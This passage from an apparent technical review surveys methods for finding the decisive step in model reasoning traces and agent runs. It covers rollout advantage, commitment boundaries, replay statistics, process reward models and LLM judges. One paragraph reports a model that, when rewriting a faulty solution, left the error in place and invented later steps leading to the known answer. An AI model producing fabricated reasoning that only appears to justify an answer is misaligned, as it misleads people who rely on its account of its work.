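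Problem difficulty could explain part of this gap, because both answers are more likely to be right on an easier problem. Liao and colleagues split the problems into three difficulty bands and still found gaps of 33 to 43 percentage points, but each band covered a wide range of difficulty. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows that difficulty alone can make a predictor look accurate. Across 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on each problem's difficulty ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 87% of the time. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the model's internal signals after four tokens. It scored 85% across problems, but 50% when comparing attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

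Liao and colleagues also changed the first step directly. They took a correct final solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared, and used the result as the first step of a new trace. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the unaltered text to 28.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 100% to 78.7% for Qwen3-235B. This is stronger evidence that early mistakes persist, but the inserted text was almost a complete solution, so an ordinary opening step would probably have less influence.

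Limiting the length of rollouts can also create apparent turning points. If each rollout is limited to 1,024 more tokens, a late prefix may succeed where an early one fails just because less work remains. Bulut tested this with two small models on 89 problems by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total token budget. Only one of the 178 model-problem pairs met his criteria for a prefix whose value a longer fresh attempt couldn't match. Continuing still beat starting again in all nine cases where an exact comparison was possible, mostly because it reached the same success rate with fewer tokens.

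In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces to find the point where the answer stopped changing. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, confidence in the answer typically made one large jump, 4.6 times the size of the second largest. They call the sentence where this jump happens the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, and confidence stayed high from then on.

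To test whether the remaining text mattered, researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they altered numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model still gave the same answer in 61% of runs. When they altered only numbers after the boundary, it gave the same answer in 95%. The second test left the original calculation intact, so the model could still read the answer from it.

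Because this method relies on forced answers, the boundary marks where the model can first state its answer, which may be well after that answer became likely. In the base-16 trace, the boundary would probably fall near sentence 41, where the model works out 19, even though sentence 13 had already made that answer likely. The boundary also depends on the final answer, whether or not it is correct, so in a case of harmful overthinking it would fall where the model starts giving the wrong answer, after it has abandoned the right one.

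How early an answer settles also seems to depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using forced answers and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, they could often predict the answer from the beginning of the trace. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, their predictions started near chance and improved gradually. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they excluded every question the model could answer without reasoning. This probably removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer earliest.

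### Why a necessary step can have zero advantage

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a long true-or-false expression. The answer depends on the step that works out one part of the expression, but the model would reach the right answer from any point in the trace.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that comes closer to measuring whether a step is necessary. They slightly change the numbers in the step, force the model to answer right after it, and record how much less likely the model's original final answer becomes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, which gives N, and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, which gives S. The score is (|N| + |S|)/2.

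The second test helps with duplicate steps, such as steps 2 and 3 in the free-pens example. Changing step 3 alone should have little effect, so N is low. If step 2 has been changed too, an intact step 3 can supply the count by itself, so S is high.

Zhao and colleagues found that only 6.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. Later steps scored higher on average, whereas Liao and colleagues emphasize the first step. These findings are compatible because a forced answer depends heavily on the latest calculation, while an early choice of method affects everything after it.

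The link between necessity and advantage can be made exact. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s, and let Q̄ be its average chance of success when it writes anything else. Then

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄

Subtracting this from Q gives A = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄), and therefore

Q − Q̄ = A / (1 − π)

Du and colleagues call the left-hand side the leave-one-out advantage. It compares a step with its alternatives, while ordinary advantage compares the step with the model's average behavior, which already includes that step. When π is close to 1, the leave-one-out advantage can be large even if the ordinary advantage is tiny. Du and colleagues did not measure the leave-one-out advantage because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

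Suppose a model solves the pen problem correctly. It first plans to split the pens into groups of five, which it does in 30% of rollouts. This plan raises its chance of success from 0.50 to 0.95. It then calculates that there are four groups and 16 paid pens, which it does in 95% of rollouts from that point. Its chance of success is 0.98 after this calculation and 0.38 after any other next step. If forced to answer immediately, the model is correct with probability 0.10 at the start, 0.15 after the plan and 0.90 after the calculation.

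| Measure | Plan | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in forced-answer accuracy | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Advantage | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The calculation gets credit under forced answering because it made the answer available. The plan gets credit under advantage because it made success likely. Both get credit under leave-one-out advantage because the model would probably have failed if either had been missing.

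Advantage is good at finding where a trace departed from the model's usual behaviour, but it can overlook a mistake that the model nearly always makes, which is the important case for debugging. Suppose the model claims in 95% of rollouts that one pen in four is free, and then succeeds with probability 0.02, compared with 0.90 when it writes something else. Before the claim, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064. The advantage of the claim is 0.02 − 0.064 = −0.044, too small to count as consequential. Yet replacing the claim with a correct step could raise the chance of success to about 0.90, which would make the claim the decisive error.

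## Whether repeated measurements single out the same step

Advantage is a difference between two probabilities, and a debugger can only estimate those probabilities by counting successful rollouts. A second set of rollouts from the same prefixes will give somewhat different counts. If a different step then has the largest estimated effect, the measurements haven't reliably identified which step matters most.

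### How many rollouts a step needs

Suppose a debugger generates n rollouts from the prefix before a step and n from the prefix after it, and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the estimated difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 50 rollouts on each side and success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, as large as the usual threshold for a consequential step. The estimated difference must be at least about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level. If a step's true effect is 0.10, its estimate reaches significance only about 17% of the time, and those significant estimates are about twice the true effect or more.

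An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 390 rollouts on each side. The 1.96 is the cutoff for the 5% test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of rollouts needed.

Long traces make this harder because the debugger tests many steps. In a 300-step trace with two consequential steps, each with an effect of 0.10, the 5% test with 50 rollouts per prefix will flag about 15 of the other 298 steps by chance and probably miss both consequential ones. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but requires many more rollouts.

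| True effect | Rollouts per side, one test | Rollouts per side, 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 4,240 |
| 0.10 | 390 | 1,060 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 270 |

These figures are for success rates near one half, where outcomes vary most. Large effects that start from a low success rate are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 4% to 50% takes only about a dozen rollouts on each side.

Du and colleagues split their rollouts into two halves, picked consequential steps using one half, and tested whether those steps replicated in the other. When they compared each pair of neighbouring prefixes separately, only 10–37% of the selected steps replicated. The results were worst for the model with thinking mode on, where the effects shrank to 15% of their original size in the other half. With their changepoint method, 97–99% of the selected steps replicated and the effects barely shrank.

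The changepoint method does better because it pools rollouts from many steps. If the success rate stays level for ten steps on either side of a jump, there are 500 rollouts on each side, and the standard error falls to about 0.03. The method's results are the best evidence that repeated measurements can agree on a step. But the analysis of both halves of the data assumes that the success rate is level between jumps, so the finding applies only to sharp jumps. Most of the thinking model's wrong answers became likely gradually.

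Even using the same random seeds does not guarantee the same result. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated the effect of single tokens in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, at points where the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability. Matteson submitted an identical batch of requests twice. Of the estimates that showed an effect in at least one pass, 9–23% had the opposite sign or showed no effect in the other. The cause was rounding. A graphics processor adds numbers in an order that depends on what else it is computing, which can slightly change the rounded result, and that tiny difference can change a token and then everything after it.

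Most of these disagreements were between a small effect and none, so averages over many tokens hardly changed. Lists of "critical" tokens were less stable. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, between 63% and 96% of the tokens selected in either pass were selected in both, depending on the model and settings. Software that fixes the order of the additions removed the disagreement completely. This makes a measurement repeatable but not more accurate, because new seeds would still give a different estimate.

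### Two banks of replays

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested repeatability for agents by making the same large measurement twice. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. Zhang fixed four turns spread over the length of each of 43 runs, for a total of 172 turns. At each turn, Zhang restored the simulator, made the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives, and let it finish the task. The effect of a turn is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

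Bank A and bank B each contained 16 continuations per action, for a total of 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations. The banks used the same turns, actions and model, and differed only in their random seeds.

Zhang compared the banks using Pearson correlation, which measures whether the effects agree in size, and Spearman correlation, which measures whether they agree in rank. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are about 0 when there is none. The table compares smaller samples from bank A with all of bank B.

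| Continuations per action in bank A | Pearson | Spearman | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

More continuations greatly improved the agreement on the size of the effects but barely improved the agreement on their order, probably because a few turns had large effects and most had almost none. For example, if one turn out of ten has an effect of 0.6, the other nine have no effect, and each bank adds a random error of about 0.05 to each turn, both banks will rank the same turn first and the Pearson correlation will be about 0.93. The order of the other nine will be random, so the Spearman correlation will average only 0.27.

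Repeated measurements can have a low Spearman correlation and still single out the same bad step, which may be all a debugger needs. The more serious problem is that hardly any of Zhang's turns stood out. In bank B, only 3 of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. In two of these, the original action was better than the alternatives, so the measurement showed the agent doing worse than average in only one turn. The typical uncertainty interval was 0.59 wide. A less cautious method of calculating the intervals would have found more effects, but the intervals would have to be far narrower to identify effects of around 0.10.

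The banks agreed more when Zhang compared only turns from the same run, which is closer to what a debugger does. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.600, with an uncertainty interval from 0.316 to 0.800. But Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs, because in the other 14 at least one bank gave all four turns the same effect, so there was no order to compare.

Ties like these are common when an agent nearly always fails. If it fails in all 80 continuations at one turn and all 80 at another, both effects are zero. In the 30 runs that had originally failed, the agent succeeded in about 4% of continuations after repeating its original action. Pairing the four turns within each of the 43 runs gives 258 pairs, of which 108 were tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

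A median correlation of 0.600 also doesn't show that the banks agree on which turn mattered most. With four turns and no ties, the correlation equals 0.6 only if the banks rank the top two turns in opposite order and do the same with the bottom two. Half of the 29 runs had a correlation at least this high, and some had a higher one, so the measurement contains real information about order, but not enough to name one turn with confidence. Zhang could still use bank A to choose better replacement actions in failed runs, because that only requires finding an action that works.

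### Replaying a coding agent

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied a much stronger agent, built on GPT-5.5. The agent read a description of a software problem and had to name the files that needed changing. They collected runs on 499 such tasks and replayed runs on 38 of them. In each replay, they restored the run at five evenly spaced points and let the agent finish eight times from each point. The outcome Y was recall, the share of the right files that the agent named.

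Their method divides the outcome among the steps. Let vₜ be the expected outcome after step t, and let v₀ be the expected outcome before the run begins. The contribution of step t is Δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁. Like advantages in a reasoning trace, the contributions add up to the final value minus the starting value:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T = Y − v₀

Because an agent's step includes a tool result, He and colleagues split each contribution further:

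Δₜ = [E(Y | prefix, action) − E(Y | prefix)] + [E(Y | prefix, action, result) − E(Y | prefix, action)]

E(Y | …) is the expected outcome given the items after the bar. The left bracket measures the effect of the agent's choice of action, and the right bracket measures the effect of the result that came back. Suppose an agent is expected to find 60% of the files, and its decision to run the test suite raises this to 70%. The tests then happen to time out, which lowers it to 40%. The step's contribution is −0.20, the sum of +0.10 for the choice and −0.30 for the result. A debugger who saw only the total would criticise a sensible decision, even though it is the test suite that needs fixing. The right bracket is zero if a tool always gives the same result for the same action, as the tools in this study did.

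Resampling cannot measure the effect of a choice if the agent always makes the same one. He and colleagues checked ten points in three runs by replaying each point four to six times. At five of them, the agent took the same action every time. It might still sometimes act differently, because an alternative with a 20% chance of being chosen will fail to appear in five replays about a third of the time. When no alternative appears, their method substitutes a different action, executes it so that the agent sees the real result, and continues from there. The estimate then describes an action that the agent might rarely choose on its own.

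The replays did not locate any step. Of 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction designed to keep false findings to about 10% of those reported. The replays took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours. The points were spread out, so each effect covered several steps, and the replays couldn't identify even the right part of a run.

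The small number of replays per point explains much of this. The outcomes had an average variance of 0.034, so with eight replays at each point, the difference between two points has a standard error of about 0.09. A stretch would have to change recall by about 0.26 for a test to detect it 80% of the time, even without correcting for 190 tests. The agent also found all the right files in 94% of the 499 tasks, which left few failures to explain.

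He et al. give a different reason why step effects were hard to find: the uncertainty depends mainly on the task. They measured how much outcomes varied among replays from the same point. After they adjusted for the average outcome, the task explained 64% of the differences in this spread, compared with about 20% in shuffled data. The position of the step explained little, and the type of tool had no detectable effect. They conclude that more replays alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

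The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because outcomes can vary equally widely before and after a step that matters a great deal. For example, success rates of 30% and 70% both give a variance of 0.21. The analysis shows that some tasks are more unpredictable than others throughout a run, but it cannot rule out a step that changes the average outcome. The lack of significant effects is good evidence that eight replays per point are too few, but weaker evidence that no step mattered.

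### What would make one step stand out

More continuations per action would improve agreement to some extent. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that doubling the data behind each of two measurements changes their correlation from r to 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, uses the formula to correct for a limited number of trials. For Zhang's banks, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.736, it predicts about 0.85 with 32 continuations per action and 0.92 with 64. Agreement on the order of turns with tiny effects would improve much more slowly, but a debugger can usually ignore those turns.

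One way to reduce compute is to train a model to predict the effects of steps and use a few replays to correct its errors. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this for agents that decide when to look for more information. A better predictor reduces the variance caused by prediction errors, but not the random variation between replays.

More data cannot help if the measure itself picks out the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem in debugging that resamples each step of a failed run and measures how often the run then succeeds. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, including the step that caused the failure, so a harmless early step can appear just as important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose resampling still has a clear effect. This method found the right step in a simulated three-step run, but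 whether an effect is "clear" depends on the number of samples. Comparing neighbouring prefixes avoids mistaking a harmless early step for the cause, because both prefixes include the same later randomness.

Sometimes no single step is the right one to blame. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Resampling from step 1 onwards lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, and resampling from step 2 lowers it to 30%. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to more than the 0.91 reduction from resampling both steps. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of other steps held fixed. In a simulation of this kind, the two steps had values of 0.44 and 0.45. Repeated measurements that alternated between these steps would not be wrong, since both contribute equally to the failure.

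*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids randomness altogether by removing an action from a successful ALFWorld run, along with any later actions that become impossible, and re-executing the rest exactly as recorded. The model generates nothing new, so the test gives the same result every time. The order of testing matters, though. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom for no reason, walks back and takes the clothes. Removing only the walk back makes the run fail, although the whole detour was unnecessary. *TrajEvolve* therefore tests the steps in order and leaves out any already found redundant, so both walks count as redundant. The method doesn't show what the agent would have done differently, and it cannot start from a failed run.

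The strongest evidence that one step can stand out comes from failures that happen repeatedly. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. They kept only failures that the same agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely avoided when restarted partway through. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps. A second model read each run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continued from the replacement five times. As a control, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action at the same step and subtracted its success rate from that of the replacement.

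The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. In one run, the agent had calculated a customer's refunds correctly but had not sent a complete email. Replacing the email in step 43 led to success in all five continuations for seven of the thirteen models, compared with one in five for the control. Five replays were enough to detect effects this large, but eight were too few for the coding agent's smaller effects.

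Even in these favourable cases, the choice of step was only fairly stable. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 runs again, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Two different models chose the same step 62% of the time. Choosing the step that most other models chose gave an average improvement of 48 points, but choosing a different step still gave 31, so many of these runs could be repaired in more than one place.

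How often failures have one clear fault seems to depend heavily on the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the step at which a failed run became impossible to rescue, meaning that the remaining correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, with a share of 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. The test is strict, because an agent that forgets to do something can still be rescued until the end, but the difference suggests that a method that works well in one domain may find few such steps in another.

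Clear faults may be rarer in stronger agents. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect repeated failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed 92% of a set of refund tasks at the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that met their initial standard. When they restarted those three runs without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. A debugger who edited a step in one of these runs and then saw the agent succeed would therefore have learned almost nothing about that step.

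## Finding the faulty step by reading a chain of thought

Measuring every step of a 300-step trace with 50 rollouts per step takes 15,000 continuations, while a judge can read the same trace in one call. Models have become good at finding the first incorrect step in a short solution, but they do much worse on long traces. It is also hard to tell much from a step's text about whether that step changed the answer.

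### Finding a mistake and correcting it

Early language models often made their answers worse when asked to review their own reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models had trouble finding mistakes or fixing them. They used 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. Annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in each trace for four of the five puzzles, and they agreed almost perfectly. On the same task, GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right answer for only 52.9% of the traces.

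The models also wrongly rejected more of the mistake-free traces when they judged steps one at a time, and more still when they reasoned about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, would find a "mistake" in 18% of mistake-free 10-step traces and 87% of mistake-free 100-step traces.

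To test correction on its own, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model kept the earlier steps, sampled up to eight replacements for the faulty one, picked one that differed from the original, and finished the trace from there. As a control, it repeated the process from a random step.

| Puzzle | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location |
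|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the true location of the mistake helped with every puzzle, and it helped most, in relative terms, on the longest traces, where a random guess rarely hits the mistake. But 56–82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and the procedure made up to 11% of the originally correct answers wrong. Simulations suggested that a judge would have to find the right location about 60–70% of the time for this kind of repair to be worthwhile. A small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained on four puzzles and tested on the fifth found it 6–38% of the time.

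### Scores on short solutions

*ProcessBench* brought the same task to mathematics. Its score combines two accuracies. E is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and C is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A judge that accepts nearly every solution scores badly because it misses errors. In a comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 96.3% of the error-free solutions to the hardest problems but located only 19.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 31.7%.

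Reasoning models do far better. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9% over the four problem sets, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o. On the hardest set, it located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the sound solutions. Both models date from 2024, so today's strongest models can probably beat these scores, at least on solutions that average five to nine steps.

A high score for locating errors doesn't show that a model can explain or correct them. *MR-Ben*, a related benchmark, tests all three skills, but *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses only its error-location task.

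Giving a model a correct solution to compare against improves its ability to find the first error only modestly. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models from 2024 on wrong solutions to grade-school problems (5.9 steps on average) and competition problems (13.3 steps). Without a reference solution, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model built for teaching, located the first error in 54.9% of the grade-school solutions and 42.5% of the competition solutions. With one, it located 64.1% and 49.7%.

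The reference solution often uses a different method from the wrong solution. In one example, the wrong solution has six steps and the reference has three, and the two share no intermediate result until the wrong solution's fourth step. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the models rewrite the wrong solution into a correct one that kept its method, then look for the error. This helped most of the models. On the harder set, Llama3.1-405B's score rose from 39.5% with the reference alone to 47.9%.

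But Qwen2.5-72B-Math's score on the easier set fell from 45.0% without a reference to 19.1% with one. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the first error in place and invented later steps that led to the known answer, even on problems it could solve by itself. Across all six models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in someone else's solution. The models also tended to locate misreadings of the question much later than they occurred. A debugger who trusted them would keep the misreading in the prefix and regenerate only later steps.

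### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step, usually by estimating whether the reasoning is still correct at that point. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as correct if there is no such step.

These models can be small, and they have improved a lot. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Math-Shepherd, an early 7-billion-parameter model, scores 31.5% on *ProcessBench*, while their own GPRM scores 74.3% with 4 billion parameters and 75.8% with 14 billion. Both GPRM scores are still well below that of o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task.

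The scores also depend on the choice of threshold. For each model, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) selects the threshold and scoring rule that work best on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, following the benchmark's procedure. Someone debugging a new kind of problem has no labelled errors to tune on, so they will probably get worse results.

Training labels are another weak point. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 for a model trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids step labels by distilling a language model's own judgments into the scorer, which presumably then misses the same errors that model does.

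The usual definition of an error also fits long traces poorly. Under this definition, given in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a prefix is either correct or erroneous, and any extension of an erroneous prefix is also erroneous. In the base-16 trace, everything after the false conclusion in sentence 11 would therefore count as erroneous, including the correct derivation of 19.

Most process reward models score each step using only the trace up to that point, so they can mistake a useful exploratory step for an error. When Zhang and colleagues hid the later steps, the scorer identified the first error in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6%, and missed the error in the rest. Including the later steps reduced wrong choices to 15.7%, largely because the scorer stopped penalising exploratory steps that later reasoning justified. GPRM also uses its own verdicts on earlier steps as input.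 It checks whether each step is valid in itself, agrees with what came before, serves the original problem, and proves useful later. This requires a finished trace, which is already available when debugging.

### Long traces and human readers

*DeltaBench* tests error-finding on the long traces of reasoning models, which often exceed 100 steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) point out that DeltaBench labels whole sections and leaves out mistakes that the model later corrects. They split 13 DeltaBench traces into 2,030 sentences, and annotators labelled the 1,171 that made a checkable claim.

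They then compared their own tool, ReasonDiag, which runs on GPT-5, with two prompts for the same model. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that a method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt from Tyen and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, prompt adapted from *DeltaBench* | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ReasonDiag | 0.31 | 0.80 |

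Even with the better prompt, more than half of the sentences that GPT-5 flagged were fine. With the other prompt, it found almost nothing, but that prompt's designers wrote it for sections, not sentences. These averages are rough because they cover only 13 traces, and the better prompt's precision ranged from 0.09 to 0.88 across them. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model.

ReasonDiag identifies the earlier steps that each step relies on. It checks factual claims through web searches and translates inferences into formal logic for a solver to test. When a step fails, the tool also flags the steps that depend on it, which shows how a mistake spreads but also spreads false alarms. Propagated errors made up 44.48% of the tool's false positives. In one trace, it rejected a correct statement about sums of consecutive integers because its search had found a similar but different claim, then flagged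 18 steps in a row. It caught every real error in that trace, but only 8% of its flags were correct.

People also have trouble finding the faulty step. Before building their tool, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose a flawed trace. Many called such traces too long, repetitive and badly organised. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept branching off and revising itself. Some users checked the initial plan, some looked for key assumptions, and one watched for repetition, so two people could easily settle on different steps.

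Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces, in sessions of about 50 minutes. A mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step trace and followed the marked links back to a subtraction in which the model failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it. Another participant examined DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about baseball statistics. The model first gave a figure as uncertain, but later steps repeated it as fact, so someone who read only those steps would have had no reason to doubt it.

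On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the tool 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for making the spread of errors clear. One said that finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it made them more accurate, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often participants correctly identified the faulty step and describe no comparison group that read the plain text.

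### Confidence scores for steps

Another approach compares a trace with other attempts at the same problem. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues sample 20 traces per problem and keep those with correct answers. A step gets a high confidence score if similar steps appear in those traces and a low score if not. A second version, called GIBS, represents each trace as a graph of steps and dependencies. It learns from such comparisons and can then score a new trace without an answer key.

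AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across three models, GIBS had an AUROC of 0.65–0.81 on questions that combine facts from several passages, but only 0.58–0.69 on competition mathematics. Asking the models whether each of their own steps was true gave 0.40–0.53, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o supplied the correctness labels, so these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

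Liu and colleagues took 50 wrong traces from each of two models and compared the lowest-scoring step in each trace with the step a person had identified as the error. The two steps matched in 30 traces from Phi-4-Reasoning and 40 from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. But the models had written these traces in a fixed format that listed each step's result and dependencies. On ordinary written solutions with human labels, GIBS had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.82 for the best version of the simpler method.

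The scores can also help a model correct itself. In one case, a question asked about the founding year of a magazine's publisher, but the model used the magazine's own founding year. Telling it that the answer was wrong did not help, but showing it the low-scoring steps did. Overall, such feedback raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5% over feedback on the answer alone. Some of that gain may have come from other parts of the step feedback, which also showed the model its previous reasoning and told it to give a different answer. A control that highlighted random steps, like the one Tyen and colleagues used, would have separated these effects.

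This approach is weakest on mistakes that the model nearly always makes. In the earlier example, 95% of rollouts include the false claim that one pen in four is free, so the model solves the problem only 6.4% of the time. If we sample 20 traces, there is a 27% chance that none is correct, leaving nothing to compare the incorrect traces with. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the answer key with a majority vote. This works when most traces are right, but in this example the false claim would become the consensus and receive a high score.

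### Which steps mattered

All these methods look for incorrect or unusual steps, but someone debugging a trace may instead want the step that changed the outcome. Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can find that step in the text, using the consequential steps from their rollout experiments as the answer key. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

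Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, one ranks the steps by estimated importance and records precision and recall at each point down the list. The area is roughly the average precision at the points where a consequential step appears.

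Suppose a 100-step trace has two consequential steps. If a judge ranks them 1st and 10th, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/10 at the second. Averaging these gives an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.60. If the judge ranks them 20th and 50th, the area is (1/20 + 2/50)/2 = 0.045. A random ranking of many steps gives an area about equal to the share of consequential steps, here 0.02.

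Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To find a realistic score, Du and colleagues used the estimates from one half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other. This gave an area of about 0.6, which they call the noise ceiling. The figure is conservative, since a reader who knew the true advantages could probably beat it.

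The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about one-ninth of the ceiling. On problems from a competition kept out of the critics' training data, it scored 0.080, about one-sixth of the ceiling there. The scores also depended on how the question was put. When the judges were asked for the probability of reaching the final answer at each point, and neighbouring estimates were subtracted, even the largest judge did no better than chance.

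They then trained the same four models as critics, using the probabilities measured with rollouts. The critics scored 0.28–0.30 (about half the ceiling) on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065–0.10 (10–20% of the ceiling) on traces that ended in a right answer.

On wrong traces, when the critics flagged only the one step in 200 they were most confident about, 55–60% of the flagged steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. But flagging so few steps would catch only about one in seven consequential steps, and precision fell to roughly half the ceiling when the critics flagged one step in 50. Some of the critics' success may also have come from an easy cue, since the consequential step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the final answer.

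These results use self-advantage, which is advantage towards the answer the model actually gave. Advantage towards the *correct* answer was harder to read from the text, and the critics scored 0.028–0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60. The difference between right and wrong traces also changed. Compared with chance, the critics did at least as well on right traces as on wrong ones, so errors are not always easier to spot than good ideas.

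The critics also performed poorly on traces written with thinking mode on, where only about 0.5% of steps were consequential. They scored 0.037–0.066 for self-advantage, compared with a ceiling of about 0.3.

These scores are low partly because advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise. A reader can see that the claim about free pens is false, but cannot tell from the sentence that the model makes it 95% of the time. A stronger judge may do better, since none of the judges was a frontier model and untuned judges improved with size. But the tuned critics' self-advantage scores hardly changed between 1.7 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that much of the missing information is not in the text.

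## Finding the decisive error in agent runs that use tools

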